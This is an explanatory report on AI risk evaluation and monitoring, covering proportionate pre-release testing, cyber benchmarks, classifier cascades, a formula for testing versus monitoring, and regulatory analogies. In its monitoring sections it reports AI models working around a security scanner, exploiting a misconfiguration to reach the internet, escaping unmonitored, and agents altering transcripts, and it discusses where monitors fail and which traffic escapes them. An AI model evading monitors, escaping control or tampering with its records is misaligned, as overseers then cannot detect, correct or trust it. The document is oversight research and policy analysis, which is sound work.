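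A regulator that knows what tests cost must still decide how much testing it can fairly demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) base their answer on EU law, which requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. The article appeared in *Science* and grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where both lead authors work, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

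An evaluation is suitable if it has enough *informational value*, meaning that it tells the assessor enough about the risk it is supposed to measure. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

- It is realistic if it reflects the conditions of actual use, such as messy inputs and incomplete information.
- It is sensitive if it can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, is not.
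- It is specific if it measures something that plays a part in the harm, such as a skill that an attacker would need.
- It is rigorous if it follows good measurement practice, so that the results are valid and repeatable.

A test can do well on some of these and badly on others. The restaurant's 1,000 typed allergy questions are specific and could be rigorous, but they are not very realistic if customers mumble their questions aloud. The article sets no pass mark and leaves the decision to case-by-case judgment, with advice from scientists.

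An evaluation is necessary, in the narrow sense used here, if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the resources needed to develop and run the test, and how intrusive it is, such as whether it requires access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupts the service.

Suppose test A scores 40 for informational value and costs $1,000, test B scores 60 and costs $5,000, and test C scores 55 and costs $8,000. C is unnecessary because B is more informative and cheaper. A and B are both necessary in the legal sense, because replacing either would mean losing information or paying more. Tests that are necessary in this sense form a Pareto frontier, along which more information always means more burden.

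In the balancing step, the regulator then picks a point on the frontier. A more demanding test is easier to justify if harm is likely or would be severe, or if the current estimate of the risk is unreliable. The regulator should also consider how large the developer is and whether the developer caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that plans to release a model three days after finishing it would have a weak case that a two-week test takes too long.

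The framework's weakness is that nobody can yet produce scores like 40 and 60. One test may be more realistic and another more rigorous, and there is no agreed way to combine realism and rigor into a single score. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on it. For now, the framework gives regulators a sensible list of questions, but two regulators could answer them differently and both claim to have followed it.

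### Three cyber tests compared

Mougan and colleagues apply the framework to the case of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests.

The cheapest is HonestCyberEval. Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*, took a version of the web server Nginx with 14 deliberately planted flaws. They gave each model the files that contained the flaw and up to 15 attempts to trigger it. OpenAI's o3-mini triggered ten flaws for $8.47, o1-preview 13 for $105.54, and GPT-4.5 only seven for $327.46. Real attackers don't know which files to look in, so success is weak evidence of danger. Failure on such an easy version can largely rule the danger out, so Mougan and colleagues treat HonestCyberEval as a screening test. (Mavroudis is a co-author of both papers.)

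*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a security expert's work and covers more stages of an attack. Testers can therefore see more easily where a model fails, and models are less likely to all score near zero or near 100 per cent. The benchmark has 40 tasks, and the tester has to set up and coordinate several systems.

CyberGym has far more tasks, drawn from real flaws in 188 software projects, so its results are statistically stronger. In each task, the model has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. A full run cost about $3,000 without extended reasoning. Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three tests are on the frontier because each offers something the others cannot match at a lower cost.

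They overstate what CyberGym tests when they call it a highly realistic, end-to-end test of finding and exploiting flaws. In its standard form, the model receives a description of the flaw and only has to trigger it, and Wang and colleagues list exploitation as future work. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the process, testing whether agents can discover, demonstrate and repair flaws, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. It still does not include a full attack.

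### Testing in stages

A regulator can use more than one of these tests. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test and moving to more demanding ones if the result is unclear or worrying. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach.

Suppose a regulator has 20 models to assess, a screening test costs $100 per model, and the full test costs $3,000. Giving every model the full test costs $60,000. If only five models pass the screening test and go on to the full one, the total is $17,000 ($2,000 for screening and $15,000 for full tests). The second price in the table below is closer to what a thorough test would cost. Running 1,507 tasks eight times each, at AISI's average of $10 a run, costs about $120,000 per model.

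| Models that go on to the full test | Total if the full test costs $3,000 | Total if it costs $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20, with no screening | $60,000 | $2,400,000 |
| 5 of 20 | $17,000 | $602,000 |
| 15 of 20 | $47,000 | $1,802,000 |
| All 20, after screening | $62,000 | $2,402,000 |

Screening saves money unless nearly every model scores high enough to need the full test anyway. Nearly all of the most advanced models now probably do. In HonestCyberEval, o1-preview had already triggered 13 of the 14 flaws, and Axios reports that many leading models score highly on routine cyber tests. Their developers may as well go straight to the full test. Screening is more useful for smaller and weaker models, whose developers are also the least able to afford the full test.

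The bigger danger is that the screening test will clear a model it should have caught. Models sometimes fail for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. o1-preview refused some of the HonestCyberEval tasks and later solved them. In CyberGym, o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and never finished. A small token budget can also make a capable model fail. Mougan and colleagues say that a model should fail "convincingly and unambiguously" before the tester stops, so somebody has to read the logs to find out why it failed.

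### "As far as possible" or "as far as reasonable"

Even with a well-designed sequence of tests, a developer has to decide when to stop testing. Lawyers have debated a similar question about how far safeguards must reduce a risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that this requirement is unworkable because a developer can always add one more precaution.

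The evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers take cost into account. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Manufacturers presumably went on considering costs, and some consultants advised them to do it in a separate document. The strict rule therefore encouraged companies to hide the calculation that an assessor would most want to see.

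Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, as in the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of a precaution, and how much less useful the precaution would make the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless.

The precautionary objection to this is strong. When a new technology poses uncertain risks, EU policy is to err on the side of caution. A developer that weighs costs against risks has a financial interest in finding that the risks are small. Engineers also have no special authority to decide how much discrimination or danger the public should accept. The wording "as far as possible" at least makes clear to companies that saving money is no excuse.

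Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that the strict rule only appears to avoid these judgements. Developers have to stop somewhere, so they stop at whatever the industry considers good practice, which large technology companies and standards bodies heavily influence. They think it is better to weigh costs openly but give them less weight than risks. The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") lets a company skip a precaution only if its burden is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk, and some practitioners demand a greater disproportion for greater risks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators and the people affected to have a say.

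The same approach applies to testing. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $50 million of harm. The expected benefit is $50,000, so the test isn't worth running on a simple comparison of costs and benefits. But if the developer must spend up to three times the expected benefit (a factor chosen only for illustration), the limit is $150,000 and it has to run the test. If the flaw could cause only $5 million of harm, the limit is $15,000 and the developer may skip the test. In practice nobody knows the probability this precisely, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that courts rarely attempt such sums and instead look for an obvious mismatch. Still, if a developer writes down its estimates, an assessor has something specific to challenge.

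The final AI Act requires developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads this as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and treats "as far as possible" as meaning the same thing. That reading would make the law workable, but developers can't be sure it is correct, because the Commission rejected the same interpretation for medical devices and the words "technically feasible" do not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the phrase would allow for cost only if read with other parts of the Act.

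Teichmann also argues that the acceptable level of residual risk must fall as technology improves, because developers have to keep up with the state of the art. If the same applies to testing, a test's high cost excuses a developer from running it only temporarily. The price of running a model of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, so a $100,000 test of today's best model might cost a small company $10,000 to $20,000 next year, when its own model reaches the same level.

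## What can monitoring after release catch?

However much a developer spends on tests, real use will produce situations the testers didn't think of. Monitoring gives the developer a chance to find them after release. Its value depends on how much of the traffic the developer can see and how quickly the developer can identify harmful use and act on it.

### Collecting and classifying traffic

Monitoring starts with a record of what the model did. For a chatbot, this is the conversation. For an agent, it also includes the commands the agent ran, the results, and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out as it works. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, by November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

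People can't read every conversation, so developers have software sort them first. The sorter that needs the least computation is an activation probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score for how suspicious a conversation looks. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. If the score is high, a larger classifier checks the conversation more thoroughly. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers, describes such designs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's screens both the request and the reply for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's is meant to detect help with cyberattacks and screens only the request.

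OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People get involved only after these. Some classifiers, such as Anthropic's, can also stop a reply while the model is still writing it, so they are a safeguard as well as a form of monitoring.

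### Why one classifier is not enough

Suppose people have a billion conversations with a model and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all will take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's work. Raising the catch rate to 100 per cent would add ten true alarms but would not reduce the number of false ones.

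Running a second classifier on only the flagged conversations helps far more. In the table, each later stage is assumed to keep 95 per cent of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly pass on 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that is harmful | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 33,000 hours |
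| Second classifier | 941 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 365 hours |
| Third classifier | 893 | 100 | 9 in 10 | 33 hours |

This improvement also means that the system misses 107 harmful conversations instead of ten. The later stages may also do worse than assumed in the table, because they receive the conversations that were hard for the first stage to classify, such as chemistry homework and crime novels. A second classifier with similar training may well make the same mistakes as the first.

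*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built such a cascade. A flag at the first stage only sends the conversation to the second classifier, so the developer can set the first to flag conversations very readily. In one version it passed on about 10 per cent of all traffic, a hundred times the share in the example above. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per conversation as the second, so the pair used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 per cent of the compute needed to run the second on everything.

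The final version of the classifiers, which uses a probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first generation increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The new rate is much lower, but it would still mean 500,000 interrupted replies in a billion conversations. If only 1,000 of the billion conversations were harmful, nearly all of the interruptions would be mistakes.

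A developer can measure a classifier's false alarms by reading a sample of its alarms. The catch rate is much harder to measure, because nothing marks the harmful conversations that the classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues had people spend more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and no single attack drew full answers to all eight target questions. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits internal traffic. These checks are sensible, but because they are tests, they mainly show how well a monitor catches the kinds of harm its designers already know about.

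### Samples, summaries and investigations

People can find some of what the classifiers miss by reading a random sample of conversations. This works well for common problems but is nearly useless for rare ones. If one conversation in 100 contains a certain kind of error, a sample of 10,000 will include about 100 examples. If only 1,000 conversations in a billion are harmful, a sample of that size has about a 1 per cent chance of including any. By the 3/n rule, finding no harmful conversations in the sample rules out only rates above 0.03 per cent, so there could still be up to 300,000 in a billion.

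A model can also summarise large numbers of conversations, so that analysts can look for patterns without reading any individual one. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents the system that Anthropic uses for this. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the system extracts general trends and leaves out private details. This design lets analysts discover a use that nobody had thought to write a classifier for, provided enough people share it, but it also makes Clio a poor way to find one dangerous person.

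Threat investigators are responsible for finding that person. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the steps. Investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, then work out what the person did and, if they can, who it was. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

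Investigation on this scale reaches only a small part of the misuse. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). When it studied accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, it had enough detail to assess 832 of them thoroughly. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of misuse, so 832 isn't a share of 1.45 million. The number of bans is also a weak measure of success, because it doesn't show how much harm those accounts did or how many others went undetected.

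Reports from customers, victims, researchers, police and journalists can reveal harms that never appear in a developer's own records. Some laws also set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that collects press articles about AI and separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm could plausibly happen. For example, its entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies the company's warning as a hazard. Because the monitor relies on press articles, it misses incidents and hazards that journalists don't cover.

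### The cost of delay

Once a developer notices a problem, it can pause a session, ban a user, add a safeguard, retrain the model or withdraw it. IT Brief UK reports that an OpenAI model openly worked around a security scanner. OpenAI responded by redesigning its monitoring to follow the direction of a whole session, and to pause the session if the model seems to be bypassing an instruction or a safety boundary.

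The harm that occurs in the meantime is roughly:

loss = harm per day × (days to notice + days to correct)

Suppose a menu update causes a restaurant chain's AI assistant to give wrong answers about allergens, and three customers fall ill each day. If the chain takes 20 days to notice the problem and one day to fix it, 63 people fall ill. If staff read the logs more often and notice after four days, the number falls to 15. Fixing the problem in an hour instead of a day would spare at most three people, so this chain should spend its money on noticing sooner.

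How soon a developer notices a problem depends on how likely each case is to come to its attention. If every case has the same independent chance c of being noticed, an average of 1/c cases will occur up to and including the first one noticed. That is two cases if half of all victims complain and 1,000 if one in 1,000 does, however long the cases take to accumulate. If a single case would be a catastrophe, even perfect detection after the fact is too late to prevent it.

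Whether monitoring can prevent harm also depends on how quickly the harm happens. Anthropic describes a group of criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Faster detection could have prevented some of those attacks. But at one software company, the same group went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so a daily review of alarms would have been too slow.

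OpenAI now uses a much shorter timetable internally. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out rules under which the system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

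People disagree about whether monitoring would have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that monitoring wasn't running at the time, in response to a physicist who cited the incident as proof that monitoring does not work. OpenAI has since claimed that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate itself, already knowing what had happened. Better evidence comes from September, when a research model took advantage of a configuration mistake to get some access to the internet, and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

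### What monitoring costs

In its August announcement, OpenAI put the overhead of its expanded monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. Monitoring $1 million of inference computing therefore costs OpenAI about $200,000, though the figure varies substantially between workloads.

For monitored work, the monitor uses 20 parts in 120, or a sixth of the total, and its share is smaller once unmonitored work is counted. Constantin (2026) therefore overstates the share in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* by calling it "a fifth of the machine". The requirement covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. From August 7 it also covered any use of tools by Astra, a stronger model that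 OpenAI had not yet released. It did not cover ordinary customer conversations, so the 20 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much computing it would take to monitor a public chatbot.

Anthropic's classifiers are a better guide to cost. The first generation added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The second design cost about 50 per cent more than the first, and the final one cost a fortieth as much as the second. If the 23.7 per cent baseline still holds, the final system adds slightly less than 1 per cent, but this is a rough estimate because the underlying models changed in between. The system is cheap partly because it looks for a narrow set of weapons-related requests, whereas OpenAI's examines whole agent sessions for several kinds of misbehaviour.

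The cost of monitoring with classifiers grows with use, while a test costs about the same however many customers the model has. If classifiers add 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, a company that spends $100,000 a year on running one pays $1,000 for them, and a company that spends $1 billion pays $10 million. But monitoring also needs staff who can answer an urgent alert within half an hour, day or night, which a large developer can arrange easily and a company of ten people can't.

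### Harms that don't show up in the traffic

Some harmful activity looks innocent to a developer who can see only part of it. A fraudster may use one model to write a polite email, another to translate it, and an ordinary website to collect the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Developers can see more of this activity if they share what they find, as Anthropic says it does with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

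Slow and diffuse harms are hard to catch because each output can look harmless on its own. Suppose a model that screens job applications scores one group 3 per cent lower than equally good candidates from another. A classifier that reads the assessments one at a time would flag nothing, because each looks reasonable. The gap appears only if somebody compares the groups' average scores over thousands of applications. Gradual effects on people, such as growing dependence on a flattering chatbot, also build up over many conversations that each seem harmless.

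Users often don't realise that something has gone wrong, so they don't complain. To try to catch these failures, OpenAI has had reasoning models look for subtle signs in how users react, which can reveal misbehaviour that the users haven't recognised. This should work when a user rephrases a question three times or abandons a task, but it is less likely to help when the user is satisfied. For example, a diner with a peanut allergy who is wrongly told that the satay contains no peanuts says thank you, and is harmed only later, after eating it.

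The record may also be unreliable when the model is an agent. Henry reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. OpenAI doesn't present monitoring as sufficient for a widely released model. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the company's system card for Astra (the safety document published with a model), in which OpenAI says that the main protection against misaligned behaviour is the model's own alignment. According to the card, monitoring is useful mainly because it makes misbehaviour more visible.

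### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and most would not want a stranger to read what they wrote. Some may stop asking about an embarrassing symptom if they think someone is watching. Once a developer stores conversations for monitoring, thieves can steal them, courts can demand them, and the developer may later want to use them for something else. The low base rate of harm strengthens this privacy objection, because with a single classifier, reviewers would read about a million harmless conversations to find 990 harmful ones.

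Anthropic acknowledges that privacy makes it harder to understand how people use its models, and developers have tried several ways to address this. Extra classifier stages save time and protect privacy. In the table above, they reduce the number of harmless conversations that reach a person from a million to 100. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, people see only the interactions that appear problematic. Clio gives analysts summaries instead of conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing, which The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes as a way to detect misuse while protecting sensitive conversations from exposure.

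These replies largely answer the worry about strangers reading private conversations, but they do less to answer the worry about storage. A developer could delete everything its classifiers don't flag, but investigators could not then look back at old conversations when they learn of a new kind of harm, and slow harms would become even harder to find. Customers have to take the developer's word for how its system works, and an outside assessor who asked to see the conversations would raise the same privacy problem. On balance, the objection is strong against long storage and routine human reading, but much weaker against automated checks that keep no record of harmless conversations.

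### Private copies and open weights

Monitoring covers only the systems that the developer has connected to it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents fell outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. This small share could still carry much of the danger, because unmonitored traffic is not a random sample. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous. According to Constantin, the model that escaped was unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. A developer that misjudges a model's abilities may therefore fail to run the monitoring that was meant to catch such mistakes.

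The gap in monitoring is larger when customers run a model on their own servers, and largest for open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and run it privately. The developer can't see those conversations, ban anyone, or make users install a corrected version or delete the old one. The number of days to correct in the delay formula therefore has no upper limit.

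Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service, which could do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require both these services and developers to secure the systems they control. That would not affect copies on private machines. Outside reports may still reveal what people do with those copies, but by then the only response left is to protect potential victims, for example by repairing the software that attackers target. For an open-weight model, the tests before release are therefore the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous ability from becoming publicly available.

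## When should a risk be tested first, and when is monitoring enough?

Open-weight models are an easy case, since any test for a serious danger has to come before release. The decision is harder when the developer keeps control of the model, because monitoring may then prevent some of the harm that a test would have prevented.

### What the choice depends on

Severity is the usual starting point for deciding what to test. In its first year, UK AISI looked mainly for the risks with the greatest potential for harm. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because harms of the same size can differ in how much of the damage anyone can prevent or repair after release. For example, a shop can refund customers its assistant overcharged but can't help a customer who has died.

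The speed and visibility of a harm also matter, because monitoring works only if somebody notices the harm in time to act. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that cyber threats are materialising faster than biological or nuclear ones because a whole attack can happen online. Making a pathogen still requires materials and laboratory work.

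A test is useful only if it measures the danger reasonably well. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people could complete the multistage work itself. An assessor who relied on the writing test alone might have raised a false alarm about those models. (Models have improved since, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about current ones.)

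A false alarm leads the developer to delay a useful product or add unnecessary safeguards that will turn away some people with legitimate requests.

### A rule for choosing

A developer that only monitors should expect a loss of p(1 − m)H, where p is the probability that the danger is present, H is the harm it would cause if nobody intervened, and m is the share of that harm that monitoring would prevent.

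Now suppose the developer can also run a test before release, at a cost of C. If the danger is present, the test detects it with probability s, which statisticians call its sensitivity. If the danger is absent, the test raises a false alarm with probability f. After any alarm, true or false, the developer delays the release or adds safeguards, at a cost of D. A true alarm therefore saves (1 − m)H and costs D, while a false alarm only costs D. The developer should test first when:

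p·s·((1 − m)H − D) > (1 − p)·f·D + C

The left side is the expected gain from true alarms, and the right side is the expected cost of false alarms plus the price of the test. The developer monitors the model either way, so the cost of monitoring cancels out.

H represents severity. Reversibility, speed and visibility all affect m, and the quality of the test determines s and f. If (1 − m)H is smaller than D, no test is worth running, however likely the danger is, because responding to it would be worse than relying on monitoring.

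The formula assumes that a positive result leads to safeguards that work. If the safeguards would prevent only a share e of the remaining harm, the term (1 − m)H becomes e(1 − m)H. For a company that intends to release the model whatever the result, e is zero, so the test costs money without preventing any harm.

### Two invented cases

In the first case, a developer's new model might help someone release a dangerous pathogen. This is unlikely, but monitoring would prevent almost none of the harm. In the second, a retailer's AI assistant might quote the wrong refunds. This is much more likely, but customers would complain and the retailer could pay them what it owes. All the figures are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

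| | Pathogen | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is present (p) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity of the test (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of harm that monitoring prevents (m) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Harm (H) | 100,000 | 20 |
| Cost of delay or added safeguards (D) | 50 | 1 |
| Cost of the test (C) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain from true alarms | 47.5 | 0.025 |
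| Expected cost of false alarms, plus the test | 10.0 | 0.595 |
| Better choice | Test first | Monitor |

For the pathogen, the gain is 0.001 × 0.5 × (95,000 − 50), or about $47.5 million, well above the $10 million it is weighed against. Only about one alarm in 200 would be real, but the test is still worthwhile because a missed danger costs $95 billion, compared with $50 million for a false alarm.

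For refunds, the gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × ($2 million − $1 million), or $25,000. Even a free test would lose money, because false alarms would cost an expected $95,000. The retailer would do better to read the complaints and correct the mistakes.

### How guesses can reverse the answer

The estimate that the pathogen danger has a one in 1,000 chance is uncertain. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected gain from testing falls to $4.7 million and monitoring becomes the better choice. The break-even point is about one in 4,700, and experts could easily disagree by more than the gap between that and one in 1,000. The harm, H, is just as uncertain. If p is one in 1,000, the test is not worthwhile when H is below about $21 billion.

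Errors in the two guesses also multiply. A developer that would prefer to skip the test could halve p and cut H to $40 billion. Neither change looks outrageous, but together they would make the formula favour monitoring. Calculating the break-even point first helps a little, because people may agree that a danger is more likely than one in 4,700 without agreeing on how likely it is.

The answer for refunds is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Even if the retailer were certain that the assistant had the fault, the test would only break even. With p at 0.05, the test would be worth running only if the harm exceeded about $248 million. Smaller errors can reverse the answer only if they occur together. For example, if p is 0.2 and monitoring prevents only half of the harm, testing is better by about $0.3 million.

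Moderate harms can therefore justify a test if they attract little notice. Suppose a model for screening job applications has a 30 per cent chance of bias that would do $20 million of harm, and monitoring would prevent only a tenth of it because applicants can't see their scores. If the test is otherwise the same as the one for refunds, it gains $2.55 million and costs $0.57 million, so the developer should test first.

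The formula compares testing with monitoring and leaves out a third option, adding the safeguards without testing. This can be the better choice when the potential harm is large and the test is mediocre. In the pathogen case, a developer that only monitors has an expected loss of $95 million, and testing reduces this to $57.5 million. Adding the safeguards without testing costs $50 million and, if they work, removes the danger completely. Testing does worse because the test misses half of all real dangers. It would need to catch about 58 per cent of them to be the cheapest option.

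The formula also gives the same weight to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 billion as to a certain loss of $100 million. Many people think catastrophes deserve more weight. A regulator that agrees can multiply H by some factor, in the spirit of the "grossly disproportionate" test for safety spending, but it should state the factor openly.

### Regulation before harm or liability after it

Economists have long studied the similar question of whether a government should regulate a dangerous activity in advance or hold people liable for any harm they cause. Liability determines who pays for the harm, while monitoring is a way to find it. But both depend on someone noticing the harm, and usually take effect after it has begun.

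Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that should decide between them:

- who knows more about the risk, the authority or the private parties
- whether those responsible could pay for all the harm
- whether they might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell concluded that societies had, broadly, been rational to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

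An AI developer with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than $5 billion, however much harm it does. If it uses that figure for H in the pathogen case, the expected gain from the test falls from $47.5 million to about $2.4 million, which is less than the test's $10 million cost. Skipping the test would then be in the company's financial interest, even though the public would be much better off if the company ran it. This is a good reason to make such a test compulsory. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) also lists minimum asset requirements as a possible response.

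In theory, courts could raise damages to correct for the chance that an injurer escapes a lawsuit. If injurers pay for only one harm in every 100, damages of 100 times the harm would restore the incentive to take care. But a developer that caused $1 million of harm would then owe $100 million, so damages would soon exceed what companies can pay. Higher damages also would not help people who never learn that a model harmed them.

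Liability has a cost advantage over regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check safe and dangerous developers alike. Shavell (2012) showed in a simplified model that this makes the negligence rule, under which people pay only if they took too little care, cheaper to enforce than regulation. The saving is a reason to examine each case in more detail. Similarly, someone investigating an AI incident can study one failure closely, while an assessor before release has to spread the same effort over many possible failures. Lawsuits are expensive once they begin, however, and estimates that Shavell cites suggest that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

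In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, so each approach makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) added another argument for checking in advance. Courts make mistakes, and firms that can't predict whether they will be liable may abandon useful activities. It can therefore be worth gathering some information about risk beforehand, setting standards based on it, and reducing or removing liability for firms that comply. This would appeal to AI developers, but removing liability would be unwise where the tests are weak. If a test misses half of all dangers, a developer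 that passed it would then have little financial reason to keep looking for the rest.

### Drugs, devices and chemicals

Drug regulation combines testing and monitoring. Companies try a new drug on progressively larger groups, usually ending with a few thousand patients, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. By the 3/n rule, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect rules out only rates above one in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 could still suffer it. Monitoring can find many of these cases, but it works less well when the side effect looks like a common illness, such as a heart attack.

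The US Food and Drug Administration's *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) explains which evidence can be collected after a medical device is approved. A manufacturer must always provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness before approval. The agency may let it resolve some of the remaining uncertainty afterwards, especially about rare harms or long-term performance, or when the type of device is well understood.

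In the 1980s, for example, the FDA approved some contact lenses for 30 days of continuous wear. A later study linked long wear to severe eye infections, and companies cut the limit to seven days. When manufacturers developed a material that let more oxygen reach the eye, they asked the FDA to allow 30 days again. The infections were too rare for a conventional study to show whether the new lenses were safer. The FDA therefore proposed a large study of related but milder eye problems before approval, followed by a much larger study covering about 5,000 patient-years of use. An AI developer could similarly test for common near misses before release and count the serious failures later, provided each failure does limited damage.

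The FDA also allows a manufacturer to release part of a product. For example, some diagnostic tests can detect both common and rare infections. If the manufacturer doesn't yet have enough data on the rare ones, it can sell the test with software that hides those results until the data arrive. An AI developer could release a chatbot in the same way, with its ability to run code switched off. This would lower D in the formula, because an alarm would delay only one feature.

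The FDA asks for more evidence before approval when a design is new. For the wires that connect a pacemaker to the heart, it generally accepts six months to two years of data before approval, followed by a longer study, because doctors know the risks well. A completely new design with new materials needs stronger evidence. The FDA also thinks it should regularly reconsider which evidence it requires before approval. *FDA Looks to Fine-Tune the Balance Between Premarket Device Data and Postmarket* (Brennan, 2016) reports that by August 2016 the agency had completed a review of the device types it had approved through this route before 2010.

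The FDA decides how much evidence a manufacturer may postpone based partly on its authority to make the manufacturer finish the later study and to withdraw approval. The FDA warns that patients could suffer if the postponed data don't arrive in time. An AI regulator that lacks these powers should ask for more evidence before release.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, sets testing requirements by quantity. The requirements increase when a manufacturer or importer reaches 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes of a substance a year, according to REACH Online's *Article 12*. In the top two bands, the company must also submit proposals for further tests. A company that reaches a new band must immediately tell the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, what extra information it needs to meet the higher requirements. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) adds that a safety assessment is compulsory from 10 tonnes, and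 that companies should gather existing data first and run new studies only as a last resort. Companies can depart from the standard requirements if they justify it.

The formula helps to explain this approach. A laboratory test costs about the same whether a company sells one tonne or 1,000, but the possible harm grows with the number of people exposed. In the refund case, the test would become worthwhile if the assistant had a little over 12 times as many customers and the harm grew in proportion. That figure assumes D stays the same, but delaying a more popular product would probably cost more.

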